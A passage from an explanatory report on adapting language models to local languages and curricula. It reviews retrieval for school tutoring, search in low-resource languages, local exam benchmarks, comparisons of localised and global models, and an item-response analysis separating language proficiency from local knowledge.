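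similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (length of *q* × length of *p*)

Texts with similar meanings should score close to 1 even if they share no words. A good embedder would place "nobody digs the soil" near "farmers do not plough".

The two searches produce different rankings, so the program has to combine them. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, use this formula:

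final score = (0.4 × keyword score + 0.6 × meaning score) × (1 + regional bonus)

The bonus is 0.3 if the passage mentions the right region and zero otherwise. The two paragraphs might compare as follows, with invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Passage | Keyword | Meaning | Combined | After bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earth rests during Raja in Odisha | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| How farmers use ploughs and bullocks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

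The festival paragraph has a slightly higher combined score than the others, and the bonus widens its lead. Many systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question and each leading passage together. Surzo and colleagues pass ten passages to theirs and keep five. The program then puts the chosen passages into the prompt with an instruction such as "answer from these passages, in five short sentences". The model now has the relevant facts from the textbook, and the pupil or her teacher can check the answer against the page.

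On the 1,000 Bengali exam questions, this kind of search raised Gemini's score to 82.8%. A more elaborate version reached 91.4%. It links each passage to its chapter, its neighbours and similar sentences elsewhere in the book, so that a heading can help the program find the text below it. This version also cut the average context about 26-fold, from 43,591 tokens to 1,651.

The gain would probably be smaller in a real classroom. The team picked exam questions that matched its four textbooks, whereas pupils also ask about topics the books don't cover. The team also didn't test Gemini without any textbook text, so we can't tell how many questions it could have answered without it.

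Retrieval can also help base new exercises on the syllabus. *Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics* (2025) describes a model that wrote questions in Malay. The model tended to write questions about definitions, such as that of an integer, when given only instructions, but it used worked examples from the curriculum notes, such as −1 − (−4), when given those too.

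### What goes wrong in low-resource languages

#### Scanned books

If a textbook exists only as page images, a program has to recognise the letters first. One misread vowel sign can turn a word into a different word or a non-word, and keyword search will then miss it. In *Acharya 2.0*, Parida, Dhal and colleagues (2026) ran text recognition on Indian schoolbooks in Hindi for classes 1 to 12, then checked the 4.3 million tokens by hand for spelling and punctuation errors. Few school systems could afford to do this in every language they teach.

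Even after that work, the tutor performed poorly. It gives the three best passages to a model with 7 billion weights, which writes the answer. On scales from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.48 for faithfulness to the passages, and the passages scored 0.28 for relevance. Some answers read well but were factually wrong. The relevance score rose to 0.49 when another model wrote the answers, even though the search was the same, so the measure is rough.

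#### Weak search

Keyword search works less well when words can take many endings. In Turkish, *kitap* means "book" and *kitaplarımızdan* means "from our books", but a simple search treats them as unrelated words. *RAGSmith* (2025) gives this as one reason searches miss relevant passages in such languages. On test questions written by language models about the Bengali textbooks, BM25, a keyword search method, put a relevant passage in its top five only 54% of the time. An embedder trained on similar questions did so 84% of the time, and a search that relied on translation did so 75% of the time.

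Embedders can also work less well in some languages than in others. In *Saidzoda-CA-EmbeddingGemma-300M*, Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026) tested a small Google embedder on 900 questions, each with its answer in one of 488 passages. It ranked the right passage first for 93.2% of the questions in English, but only 51.7% in Tajik. A language model that relied on this search would get the wrong passage first for nearly half of the Tajik questions.

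Fixing this problem takes relatively little computing, because the developer can train the embedder without retraining the language model. The team trained the embedder first on Tajik, then on a mix of Tajik, Kazakh, Uzbek and Kyrgyz, using questions written mostly by a language model. The Tajik score rose to 77.7%, and the second round took about three hours on one chip. A larger embedder that anyone can download scored 79.1% without this training, so it makes sense to compare existing embedders before training one.

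In *KinyaColBERT*, Nzeyimana and Rubungo (2025) found that search in Kinyarwanda farming documents had similar problems, mainly poor coverage of the language and bad word splitting. Their purpose-built search model beat leading commercial ones.

#### Different words in the textbook and on the web

A textbook may use a term or a story that rarely appears online. In *PustakAI* (2025), a Llama 4 model did very well on a popular general-knowledge test but far worse on questions from India's national textbooks when it wasn't given the relevant passage. Those questions depended closely on the books' wording. The general-knowledge test may also have been in the model's training data, which would exaggerate the difference.

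Searching the web instead of the textbook may not help much. On the questions Chen and colleagues collected, web retrieval raised the score from 21.1 to 25.9, and also translating into English made no further difference. GPT-5.2 gained four or five points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Confusion over a local term or idiom accounted for 19% of wrong answers in their main test, which used no retrieval. *CORAL* (2026) proposes choosing the most relevant regional collections before searching, then checking whether the passages are sufficient and searching again if they aren't.

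The language of the passages can also affect the language of the reply. In *CUS-QA* (2025), models with retrieval often answered English questions about Ukraine in Ukrainian, despite instructions to the contrary. A school that gives a model English passages to answer an Odia question should check whether the model replies in English.

### Region-aware retrieval in a contest

Simorgh, the system with the regional bonus, entered the multiple-choice track of SemEval-2026 Task 7. The questions were in English, and the wrong options came from other countries, so answering correctly required knowledge of what people do in the place in question. Simorgh puts the five best passages before the question. It then compares the probabilities that its language model, a compressed Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, assigns to the letters A, B, C and D.

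Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues report that retrieval made performance more stable across languages, though gaps remained for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. The evidence for greater stability is thin because they compare their gaps with those "typically observed" in models without retrieval, and report no test of their own model without it.

The contest results also suggest that retrieval didn't help. Simorgh averaged 77.0%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1 and 89.6% for a Qwen3 model that the organisers ran, both without retrieval. Simorgh scored 68.2% on Sweden and 90.3% on Ecuador, while GPT-4.1 scored 92.4% and 99.2%. Sweden has plenty of digital text, so irrelevant passages may have caused the model to miss questions it would have got right without them. The formula may also have hurt performance, because BM25 scores can be far above 1 and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them.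 Without rescaling, keywords would count for much more than 40%.

Retrieval had mixed results elsewhere in the contest. The best retrieval system on the short-answer track used GPT-5.2 and averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without retrieval, but it scored 10 points higher in Basque and 14 lower in Singaporean Tamil. Another team, CultRAG, found that retrieval helped with questions about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered scores on questions about Britain and the United States.

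CultRAG suggests using retrieval only when the model is unsure. This requires the model's confidence to be reliable, but Chen and colleagues found that on local questions, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

### Keeping the whole textbook in the prompt

A developer can also skip the search and keep whole chapters in the prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, designed such a system for Vietnamese schools. They want it to run on a school's own machines because they read Vietnam's data rules as forbidding schools to send pupils' records to foreign servers. They also cite ChatGPT's errors about Vietnam. It once described Emperor Quang Trung and Nguyen Hue as two different kings, though Nguyen Hue was the emperor's birth name.

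The first part of the system speeds up replies to long prompts. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and normally uses all of them to write each new token. DeepEdu-F measures which stored tokens the pupil's question draws on most and selects about 8,000, including the text just after each strong match, where the answer often is. The model writes the whole reply from this selection. The rest stays in memory, so the next question can draw on a different part of the chapter.

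With 256,000 tokens in memory and three requests at once, the time per token fell from 21.0 to 6.8 milliseconds. A 300-token reply would take about two seconds instead of six. Average accuracy on two sets of long-text tests fell by less than two points. The method did badly on tasks that depended on the entire text, such as counting its most common words.

The second part is a "playbook", a set of written lessons that the model receives with each task. During preparation, the model attempts tasks with known answers, diagnoses its mistakes and edits the playbook. The first version could only add lessons. On a financial labelling test, the playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, while accuracy rose to 57% and then fell to 7%. The final version can also rewrite, merge and delete lessons, and it consults a record of confirmed past mistakes.

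Compared with the add-only method, the final version raised accuracy from 70.0% to 80.5% on financial formulas and from 53.6% to 59.7% on financial labelling. On tasks that involve operating apps, the average score rose from 9.3% to 16.3%. None of these tests used Vietnamese textbooks, and the team leaves that evaluation to future work. Building a playbook for schools would also require enough local questions with reliable answers.

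### Retrieval compared with further training

Studies that test retrieval alone against further training alone on the same local school questions are hard to find. *Gurukul AI* (2026) comes closest. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions and answers from Indian textbooks, then added retrieval. The combination scored highest. Without retrieval, the answers' similarity in meaning to the reference answers fell by 13%, and their overlap in wording fell by 6% to 8%. Retrieval clearly helped, but the study didn't test it without training, so it is unclear whether the training was necessary.

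Researchers have compared these methods directly on questions that aren't local. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) used QASC, a set of English school-science questions with eight options each. Retrieval raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on all three models, while continued pretraining barely raised it. Supervised fine-tuning on example questions and answers scored highest, but a developer would need a large set of local questions and answers to repeat that result.

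Continued pretraining did much better in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), where a model first generated a lot of new text from a small collection of documents. Training on this text gave more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and using both worked better still. Perhaps a model must be trained on many wordings of a fact before it can use it. For a language with one textbook per subject, retrieval is easier to start with, as long as someone has checked the scans and tested the search in that language.

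## Do localised models score higher on local exams?

Localised models usually score higher than their base models, the ones their developers started from, on questions about their own region. They gain much less in maths and science, and most still score below the best global models. Comparing a localised model with its base model measures what the extra training achieved, but a school choosing a model needs to know how it compares with the best global model of the same date.

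### How researchers build local exam tests

Many non-English tests of language models are translated from English ones, especially MMLU, and keep their content. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) cites an analysis of MMLU in which 28% of the questions needed culturally specific knowledge and 84.9% of the geographical ones centred on North America or Europe. A model could therefore do well on an Estonian translation while knowing almost nothing about Estonia. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that some questions also stop making sense when translated, such as a request to list items starting with A in a language without that letter.

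Tests of models on local exams use papers that ministries, universities and licensing bodies wrote for people in their own country. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The questions come from school and university exams, professional tests for doctors and lawyers, and driving tests. About 60% were newly collected, and the rest came from existing datasets in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Turkish.

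Software extracted the new questions from PDFs and web pages. Native speakers then compared them with the originals, corrected mistakes and removed any question that depended on a picture or a table, so INCLUDE leaves out geography questions that rely on maps. For most experiments the team used a sample of 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language, 500 from subjects with regional content and 50 from science and maths.

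Lillepalu and Alumäe built a similar test for Estonia. It includes 1,614 multiple-choice questions from the country's state school exams of 2003 to 2024, covering physics, chemistry, biology, geography, history, civics and Estonian as a second language. One question, on whether identical twins are of the same sex, different sexes or either, isn't specific to Estonian culture, and a model can answer it with knowledge it learned in English. To test local knowledge more directly, they added 800 questions from an Estonian board game, such as which island usually hosts the Nargen Opera's concerts.

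Local exams are only partly about local matters. Romanou and colleagues classed about a third of INCLUDE's questions as culture-agnostic, though they labelled whole exams rather than single questions. The culture-agnostic questions include some of the hardest. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, got its lowest scores in subjects such as maths and chemistry, so a low overall score doesn't prove that a model lacks local knowledge. History allows a fairer comparison, because many countries test both world history and their own. GPT-4o did better on world history than on local history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu.

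A successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026), has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages. GPT-5.5 labelled each question separately, distinguishing regional facts recorded in English reference works, such as major historical events, from those found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample.

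### What leaked questions and multiple choice do to the scores

Exam papers and their answer keys often go online after the exam. If they end up in a model's training text, the model may memorise the answers. Suppose a model could answer 60% of the questions on a paper without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the paper. It gets the memorised fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%.

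Exam questions that leak into training data could favour either side in a comparison. A developer who trains a model further on Brazilian websites may add past Brazilian exam papers that were missing from the base model's training data, which would exaggerate the gain. A global model's much larger collection of web text may contain the same papers, which would hide the regional model's advantage.

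The safest check is to use an exam held after the developers of every model in the comparison had finished collecting training text. Keeping questions off the web also helps. Romanou and colleagues planned to release INCLUDE in batches over four months, and about 78% of INCLUDE-2.0 was new, unpublished material. This protects a test only until developers train their next models on it.

Multiple choice also rewards guessing. If a model knows 40% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, it should score 40 + 60/4 = 55%. To undo this, researchers can calculate

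share known = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

where chance is 25 for four options. Here, (55 − 25) / 75 gives the original 40%. The correction matters most for weak models. A rise from 30% to 40% looks modest, but it means that the share of answers the model knows has tripled, from about 7% to 20%.

The rules for accepting an answer can also change the results. When Romanou and colleagues let GPT-4o write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its average score on INCLUDE rose by 3.1 points, but it gained 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. In these languages it often explained the context before giving its answer, so the shorter limit cut it off and made it seem to know less than it did.

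A test may also stop distinguishing between models as they improve. Liu and colleagues suspect this is happening to INCLUDE, because a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights scored nearly as high as one with 235 billion.

### Localised models against their base models

#### Basque

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) tested local knowledge with 4,756 trivia questions, each with three options. About half concern the Basque Country, such as the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of Basque pelota. The rest are of general interest, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Professional translators produced an English version from the Basque originals. The team searched Google for the exact wording of some of the questions and found no copies.

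They compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a model that the same university had made by training Llama 2 further on Basque text, mostly news. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Local, in Basque | Global, in Basque | Local, in English | Global, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 64.3 |
| Latxa 7B | 49.5 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 53.3 |
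| Llama 2 70B | 37.4 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 77.7 |
| Latxa 70B | 64.9 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 73.6 |

In Basque, Latxa 70B scored 27 points higher than Llama 2 70B on local questions and 18 points higher on global ones. Corrected for guessing, the local scores were about 6% for Llama 2 70B and about 47% for Latxa 70B. Part of this gain came from better comprehension of the questions. The English version mostly removes that advantage, and Latxa 70B still gained 13 points on its local questions, while losing 4 on global ones. It had learnt facts about the Basque Country from Basque text and could use them in English. The smaller Latxa model lost 11 points on global questions in English.

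Gains on exams may be smaller than on trivia. In the catastrophic forgetting experiment described earlier, Elhady and colleagues found that training Llama 2 7B on Basque and English raised its score on Basque exam questions from 28.8% to 34.2%, and its trivia score from 29.5% to 44.5%.

The Basque group has since moved from Llama 2, released in 2023, to Llama 3.1. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of Basque text and example instructions. Adding Basque text raised average accuracy on Basque tests by up to 12 points. The gain was largest when the model had no other training in Basque, and small when the starting model had already been trained on the same text once.

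Adapting a model helps less when the base model is better. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026) compares the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and the newer Latxa on everyday physics rather than exam questions. Llama was slightly better at classifying stories in standard Basque (84.8% against 81.5%). Latxa was ahead on two finer measures of reasoning, by 0.4 and 3.8 points, and did best on every measure in the western dialect.

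#### Brazilian Portuguese

Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, found a similar pattern with university entrance exams. In *Sabiá*, Pires, Abonizio and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 65B on 10.4 billion tokens of Portuguese for about $80,000. They evaluated it on 14 tests, seven originally in Portuguese and seven translated from English. The Portuguese tests included ENEM, the national university entrance exam, as well as tweets and reading tasks.

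On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the extra training raised the average from 59.1 to 69.2 on the Portuguese tests, but only from 68.4 to 69.6 on the translated ones. Anyone using only translated tests would have concluded that the Portuguese training hardly mattered. Entrance exam scores were among those that rose most, and the team suggests that the model had learnt about Brazil's history, geography and literature.

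Leaked answers can't explain the gain on one exam, ENEM 2022, because the training text ended in February 2022 and the exam became public that November. The gain was above the average for all the tests, though its exact size is uncertain because the exam supplied only 118 questions.

#### Japanese

Comparing one model with its base can't show whether the result depends on one developer's choices. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) instead compared 35 models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. They included Japanese models trained from scratch, English models trained further on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese, and models that were mainly English or multilingual.

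Models' English scores correlated strongly with their Japanese scores in academic subjects (0.91), arithmetic (0.94) and programming (0.98), so training on Japanese text seemed to add little in these areas. English scores were a poor guide to how well a model answered questions about Japan, including its history, geography and well-known people.

The team then used principal component analysis, a method that reduces many test scores to a few underlying ones. One underlying score reflected general ability and accounted for 65% of the variation between models. Another accounted for 15% and reflected knowledge of Japan and skill in translating between English and Japanese. They compared these scores with the effort that had gone into each language:

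training effort in Japanese = number of weights × number of Japanese training tokens

The score for Japanese knowledge and translation rose with the logarithm of the compute used to train on Japanese text (a correlation of 0.78), but hardly at all with the compute used on English text (0.16). General ability correlated strongly with the compute used on English (0.92). The pattern held without the models first trained in English, so the training method is less likely to explain it.

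However, Saito and colleagues tested academic subjects with a translation of MMLU. Their finding that models don't need Japanese training text for these subjects probably holds for physics, but may not for civics or Japanese history as schools teach them. They left Japan's own admission exams for later work.

Results for Swallow, a family of models trained further on Japanese, also depend on the subject. *JOR-Bench* (2026) compares Swallow with its base model, Qwen3, on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. On questions in Japanese, Swallow scored on average 23.5 points lower than Qwen3 at 8 billion weights and 7.4 points lower at 32 billion. But the larger Swallow scored 25.6 points higher on one set of hard problems, and on another set, which model scored higher depended on the software library they had to use.

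Swallow did better on specialised Japanese knowledge. *Adapting Methods for Domain-Specific Japanese Small LMs* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-weight version of Swallow averaged 2.82 on 100 technical questions about topics such as construction standards, while Qwen2.5 7B averaged 2.42. Swallow did not start from that Qwen model, so the difference may not come from the Japanese training alone.

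#### When localisation doesn't help

Training on more text in a local language doesn't always improve a model's local knowledge. Gnani.AI's retrained model, for example, improved in Indian languages but scored lower than before on a test of Indian culture. The base model already did well on that test, so its score had further to fall than in the Basque case.

Instructions alone helped exam scores even less. Romanou and colleagues added a sentence to INCLUDE's prompts that named the region and asked the model to consider the local culture. GPT-4o scored 77.3% without the sentence and 76.2% with it. They suggest that the language of the question already indicated the region.

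### Localised models against the best global models

#### Basque models from 2024 and 2025

Latxa 70B improved greatly on Llama 2 but still scored below the best commercial models of early 2024. On local questions in Basque, it scored 64.9%, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 71.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. On global questions, it was at least 17 points behind both.

Etxaniz and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B, which had no special Basque training. It scored 57.4% on the local questions, 20 points more than Llama 2 70B. One new generation of a global model therefore brought most of the improvement that Latxa gained from training on Basque text. On global questions, Llama 3 was 10 points ahead of Latxa. A regional model can lose its lead quickly unless its developers repeat the training on newer base models.

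In 2025, Sainz and colleagues ran a public trial in which about 1,680 Basque speakers wrote their own requests and compared pairs of anonymous answers, rating content and language separately. The trial produced 12,890 judgments in 14 days. The group reports that its model, based on Llama 3.1 70B, was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trial is better evidence of usefulness than a trivia score, though most participants had a degree, and their requests may have had little in common with school exams.

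#### Estonian school exams

Lillepalu and Alumäe's benchmark allows both comparisons on the same exam questions. It covers 6 base models and 26 instruction-tuned ones, including EstLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that an Estonian project trained further in 2025. All the benchmark's main tests come from Estonian sources. The table's last column gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had to put an adjective and a noun into one of Estonian's grammatical cases.

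| Model | Weights (billions) | State exams (%) | Trivia (%) | Word forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 9.9 |
| EstLLM | 8 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 73.6 | 42.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 81.7 | 53.0 | 68.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 88.0 | 59.8 | 87.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not public | 90.5 | 81.6 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 89.7 | 88.9 | 95.5 |

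The Estonian training greatly improved the model's grammar and local knowledge, but raised its exam score by only 3.3 points, or about 53 of the 1,614 questions. Many of the exam questions test science. The published score combines all seven subjects, so the gain in history or civics could be larger.

EstLLM did very well on trivia for its size. It beat the version of Llama 3.1 with 50 times as many weights and almost matched Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 125 times as many. But on the exams it scored 16 points lower than Google's Gemma 3 12B, a global model that a school could run on similar equipment. A school that needed an open model of this size would have to choose between better Estonian and better exam results. The best commercial models led by a wide margin on trivia, but on the exams Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 2.5 points ahead of the open model Kimi K2.

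The exam scores also matched people's preferences fairly well. Volunteers compared answers from 12 models to 57 open questions, 47 of them translated and adapted from an English set and 10 written about Estonia. Across the models, the correlation between these preferences and exam scores was 0.86. The two did not always agree. For example, volunteers preferred DeepSeek V3's answers to GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o scored 8 points higher on the exams.

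Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same kind of comparison, and its ratings correlated at 0.94 with the volunteers'. Claude was one of the 12 models compared, which might have biased the result, but it ranked itself third, while the volunteers ranked it first. The comparison took place in March 2025, before this version of EstLLM existed, so neither the volunteers nor Claude judged the localised model.

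#### Brazilian exams from 2023 to 2026

Maritaca AI has compared its models with OpenAI's since 2023. That year, Sabiá-65B scored 69.2 on the Portuguese tests, slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 67.9 but well below GPT-4's 78.8. Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sabiá-2* that their best model equalled or beat GPT-4 on 23 of 64 Brazilian exams, at a tenth of the price per token, but was weak in maths and programming. Maritaca AI's *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) extended the comparison of price and performance to 70 exams.

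The company's *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, February 2026) uses questions from 13 exams held after the cutoff date of the model's training text, including ENEM and the exams for accountants, lawyers and foreign-trained doctors. The table adds two other kinds of legal test. In the first, the model matches excerpts to Brazilian federal laws. In the second, it writes legal documents as a candidate lawyer or judge would, for a mark out of 10.

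| Model | 13 exams (%) | Federal laws (%) | Lawyer's writing | Judge's writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | 86.6 | 97.4 | 7.49 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82.0 | 65.9 | 6.33 | 4.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.0 | 67.3 | 6.40 | 4.88 |
| GPT-5.2, instant | 88.0 | 84.0 | 8.07 | 6.66 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.3 | 8.73 | 6.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 95.0 | 88.6 | 8.90 | 7.48 |

Sabiá-4 scored higher than the two open Chinese models on the exams but 8.4 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap exists because Sabiá-4 doesn't yet work through problems at length before answering, whereas Gemini and GPT-5.2 do at their high settings. Sabiá-4 was only 1.4 points behind the instant version of GPT-5.2.

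The timing of the exams protects against leaks into Sabiá-4's training, but some competitors may have trained on later text that included the exams, which could exaggerate those competitors' lead. Laitz and colleagues work for the company or its partner. They do not give the model's size or name its base model, so their results can't show how much the Portuguese training contributed.

The effect of local training was clearest in the legal tests. Sabiá-4, which was trained on a large collection of Brazilian legal text, recognised laws far better than any competitor. But Gemini and both versions of GPT-5.2 were better at writing a lawyer's document or a judgment, which requires applying the law. A pupil who needs an explanation may likewise get more from a model that reasons well than from one that has memorised more local material.

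#### What INCLUDE-2.0 adds

Large global models still have gaps that a local developer could fill. In INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 79.7% across the 91 languages, GPT-5.5 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 74.5%. Gemma 4 31B was the best open model, with 67.3%. The commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on facts that appear mainly in local sources than on widely documented regional facts.

Covering many languages is not enough to fill those gaps. Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model designed for a wide range of languages, scored 38.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 54.5%. Each model had to answer with a letter, so some of the difference may come from failures to follow that format.

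Romanou and colleagues did not test any model built for a single country. In 36 of the 91 languages, some other model scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight. A ministry choosing a model should therefore test the candidates on recent exams in its own language, and look at history and civics separately from maths and science.

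## When a model fails in a local language, does it lack the knowledge or the language?

A model can lack either, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose a model wrongly answers a question in Odia about why farmers don't plough during the festival of Raja. If it never learnt about the festival, it needs more text about Odisha or a page from the textbook. If it knows about the festival but misreads the Odia, it needs more training in the language or a translation of the question. A low score on an exam in Odia doesn't show which problem the model has.

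The simplest check is to ask the same question in English. Researchers have done this many times, with conflicting results.

### Is it better to ask in English?

In an early study, *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) had models translate each question into English themselves before answering it. On five tasks, the models consistently did better this way than when they answered in the original language. They had no outside translator, so they must already have had abilities that they couldn't fully use in other languages.

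Translating questions into English helps much less when they are about local matters. Etxaniz and colleagues used a separate translation program to translate the Basque questions in BertaQA, the trivia test described earlier, into English. Llama 2 70B then scored 16.8 points higher on general questions but only 5.3 points higher on questions about the Basque Country. Latxa 70B, which had extra training in Basque, lost 6.8 points on general questions and 18.6 on local ones. *Is Translation All You Need?* (2024) concludes that translating into English works well for many tasks, but that the native language is better for questions about culture. Its cultural test covered only two models, both optimised for Chinese.

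Other comparisons favour the local language. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote questions about local topics in 31 languages, and people translated the non-English ones into English. Scores were higher in the original languages than in English by 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o, though some weaker models did better in English. Even the best models answered different questions correctly in the two languages. Of those they got right in at least one, they got fewer than half right in both.

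Models scored 36.4% on the practical cultural tasks in *CulturALL* (2026) when prompted in English, about 8 points lower than when prompted in the original languages. But the benefit of using the local language varies. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked eight models about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool. Asking in the local language raised the average score by 15.7 points for Indonesia and 8.8 for China, but lowered it by about 1 point for Iran.

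These results conflict partly because two effects oppose each other. A model usually understands English best, but it may recall a fact about Iran more easily in Persian if it learnt the fact from Persian text. The difference between its scores in the two languages shows only which effect was larger.

### Separating proficiency from knowledge

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately by testing 79 models in 13 languages on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The culture-agnostic set has 2,058 questions from a translated version of MMLU. The culture-specific set comes from local exams and similar sources, including INCLUDE, and native speakers removed any question that didn't depend on local knowledge. It has between 73 and 1,000 questions depending on the language, with the fewest for Japanese and the most for Chinese, Hindi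 and Korean. The models answered both sets in the local language and in English. Zhang and colleagues kept only models that scored above 35% on every set.

#### The item response model

The two sets may not be equally hard, so a fall of ten points on one may not mean the same as a fall of ten points on the other. The team therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that places the difficulty of questions and the ability of models on one scale:

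P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Each question has the same difficulty in both languages, but for each local language, a model has four abilities, one for each combination of question set and language. Struggling with Telugu therefore lowers a model's ability in Telugu rather than raising the difficulty of the questions.

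The team then calculated three gaps:

proficiency gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions

local gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-specific questions

knowledge gap = local gap − proficiency gap

A model presumably has no more knowledge of physics in Telugu than in English, so the proficiency gap should measure how much its performance drops from working in Telugu. A positive knowledge gap means that performance drops less than this on questions about the region, or even improves in Telugu.

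Telugu and Nepali form the group with the least digital text. Their average proficiency gap is −1.22 and their average local gap is −0.27, so the knowledge gap is

−0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95

If a model answers a question correctly half the time in English, a drop of 1.22 lowers that to 1 / (1 + e^1.22) = 23%, and a drop of 0.27 lowers it to 43%. Switching from English to Telugu or Nepali therefore lowers accuracy much more on a physics question than on one about a local festival.

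#### What the models did

The table gives the average gaps for the four groups of languages, ordered from least to most digital text. Some knowledge gaps differ by 0.01 from the result of the subtraction because of rounding.

| Languages | Proficiency gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
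| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The proficiency gap averaged −0.79 and was never positive, even in French and Chinese. The local gap was mixed, so models often scored higher in English on the raw comparison. But the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models usually have better access to local knowledge in the local language, but that weak proficiency hides this advantage.

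Models from a region had a larger knowledge gap in that region's language than other models did. The six Chinese models averaged 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for other models. The two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged 1.25 in Arabic, compared with 0.65, and the three French models averaged 1.05 in French, compared with 0.75. EuroLLM, built for many European languages, showed no such advantage.

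The four commercial models in the study (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had some of the smallest proficiency gaps, and in most languages they answered the culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English. Among open models, the local gap also tended to improve with size.

In the study, developers had adapted five of the models to a single language by continued pretraining or fine-tuning. Two were for Greek and one each for Polish, Persian and Arabic. All five did better on culture-specific questions in the local language than in English. Their proficiency gaps were 0.25 to 0.52 smaller than the average for general models in the same language. Their knowledge gaps were 0.32 to 0.44 larger than the same average for Greek and Polish, but 0.16 smaller for Persian and Arabic. Adaptation seems to improve proficiency more reliably than it improves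 access to local knowledge.

The comparison is rough because each adapted model is compared with an average of general models rather than with its own base model. A gap can also shrink because a model's English gets worse, as Latxa 7B's did after Basque training.

### Could translation errors produce the same result?

The culture-agnostic questions started in English, so the local-language versions are translations. The culture-specific questions started in the local language, so there the English versions are translations. If errors in translation make questions harder, they lower the local-language score on one set and the English score on the other. Both effects increase the knowledge gap:

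measured knowledge gap = true knowledge gap + cost of translating from English + cost of translating into English

A model with no special access to local knowledge in the local language would therefore still show a positive gap.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a question is equally hard in every language. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific questions into English, and native speakers rated each translation. The share of questions with serious translation errors ranged from 0% for Telugu to 7% for Nepali, and the team kept only translations with the top rating. For the culture-agnostic questions, the team used existing translations, which it describes as high quality. The paper doesn't discuss the fact that the two sets were translated in opposite directions, and its limitations section doesn't mention translation.

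#### How large the effect could be

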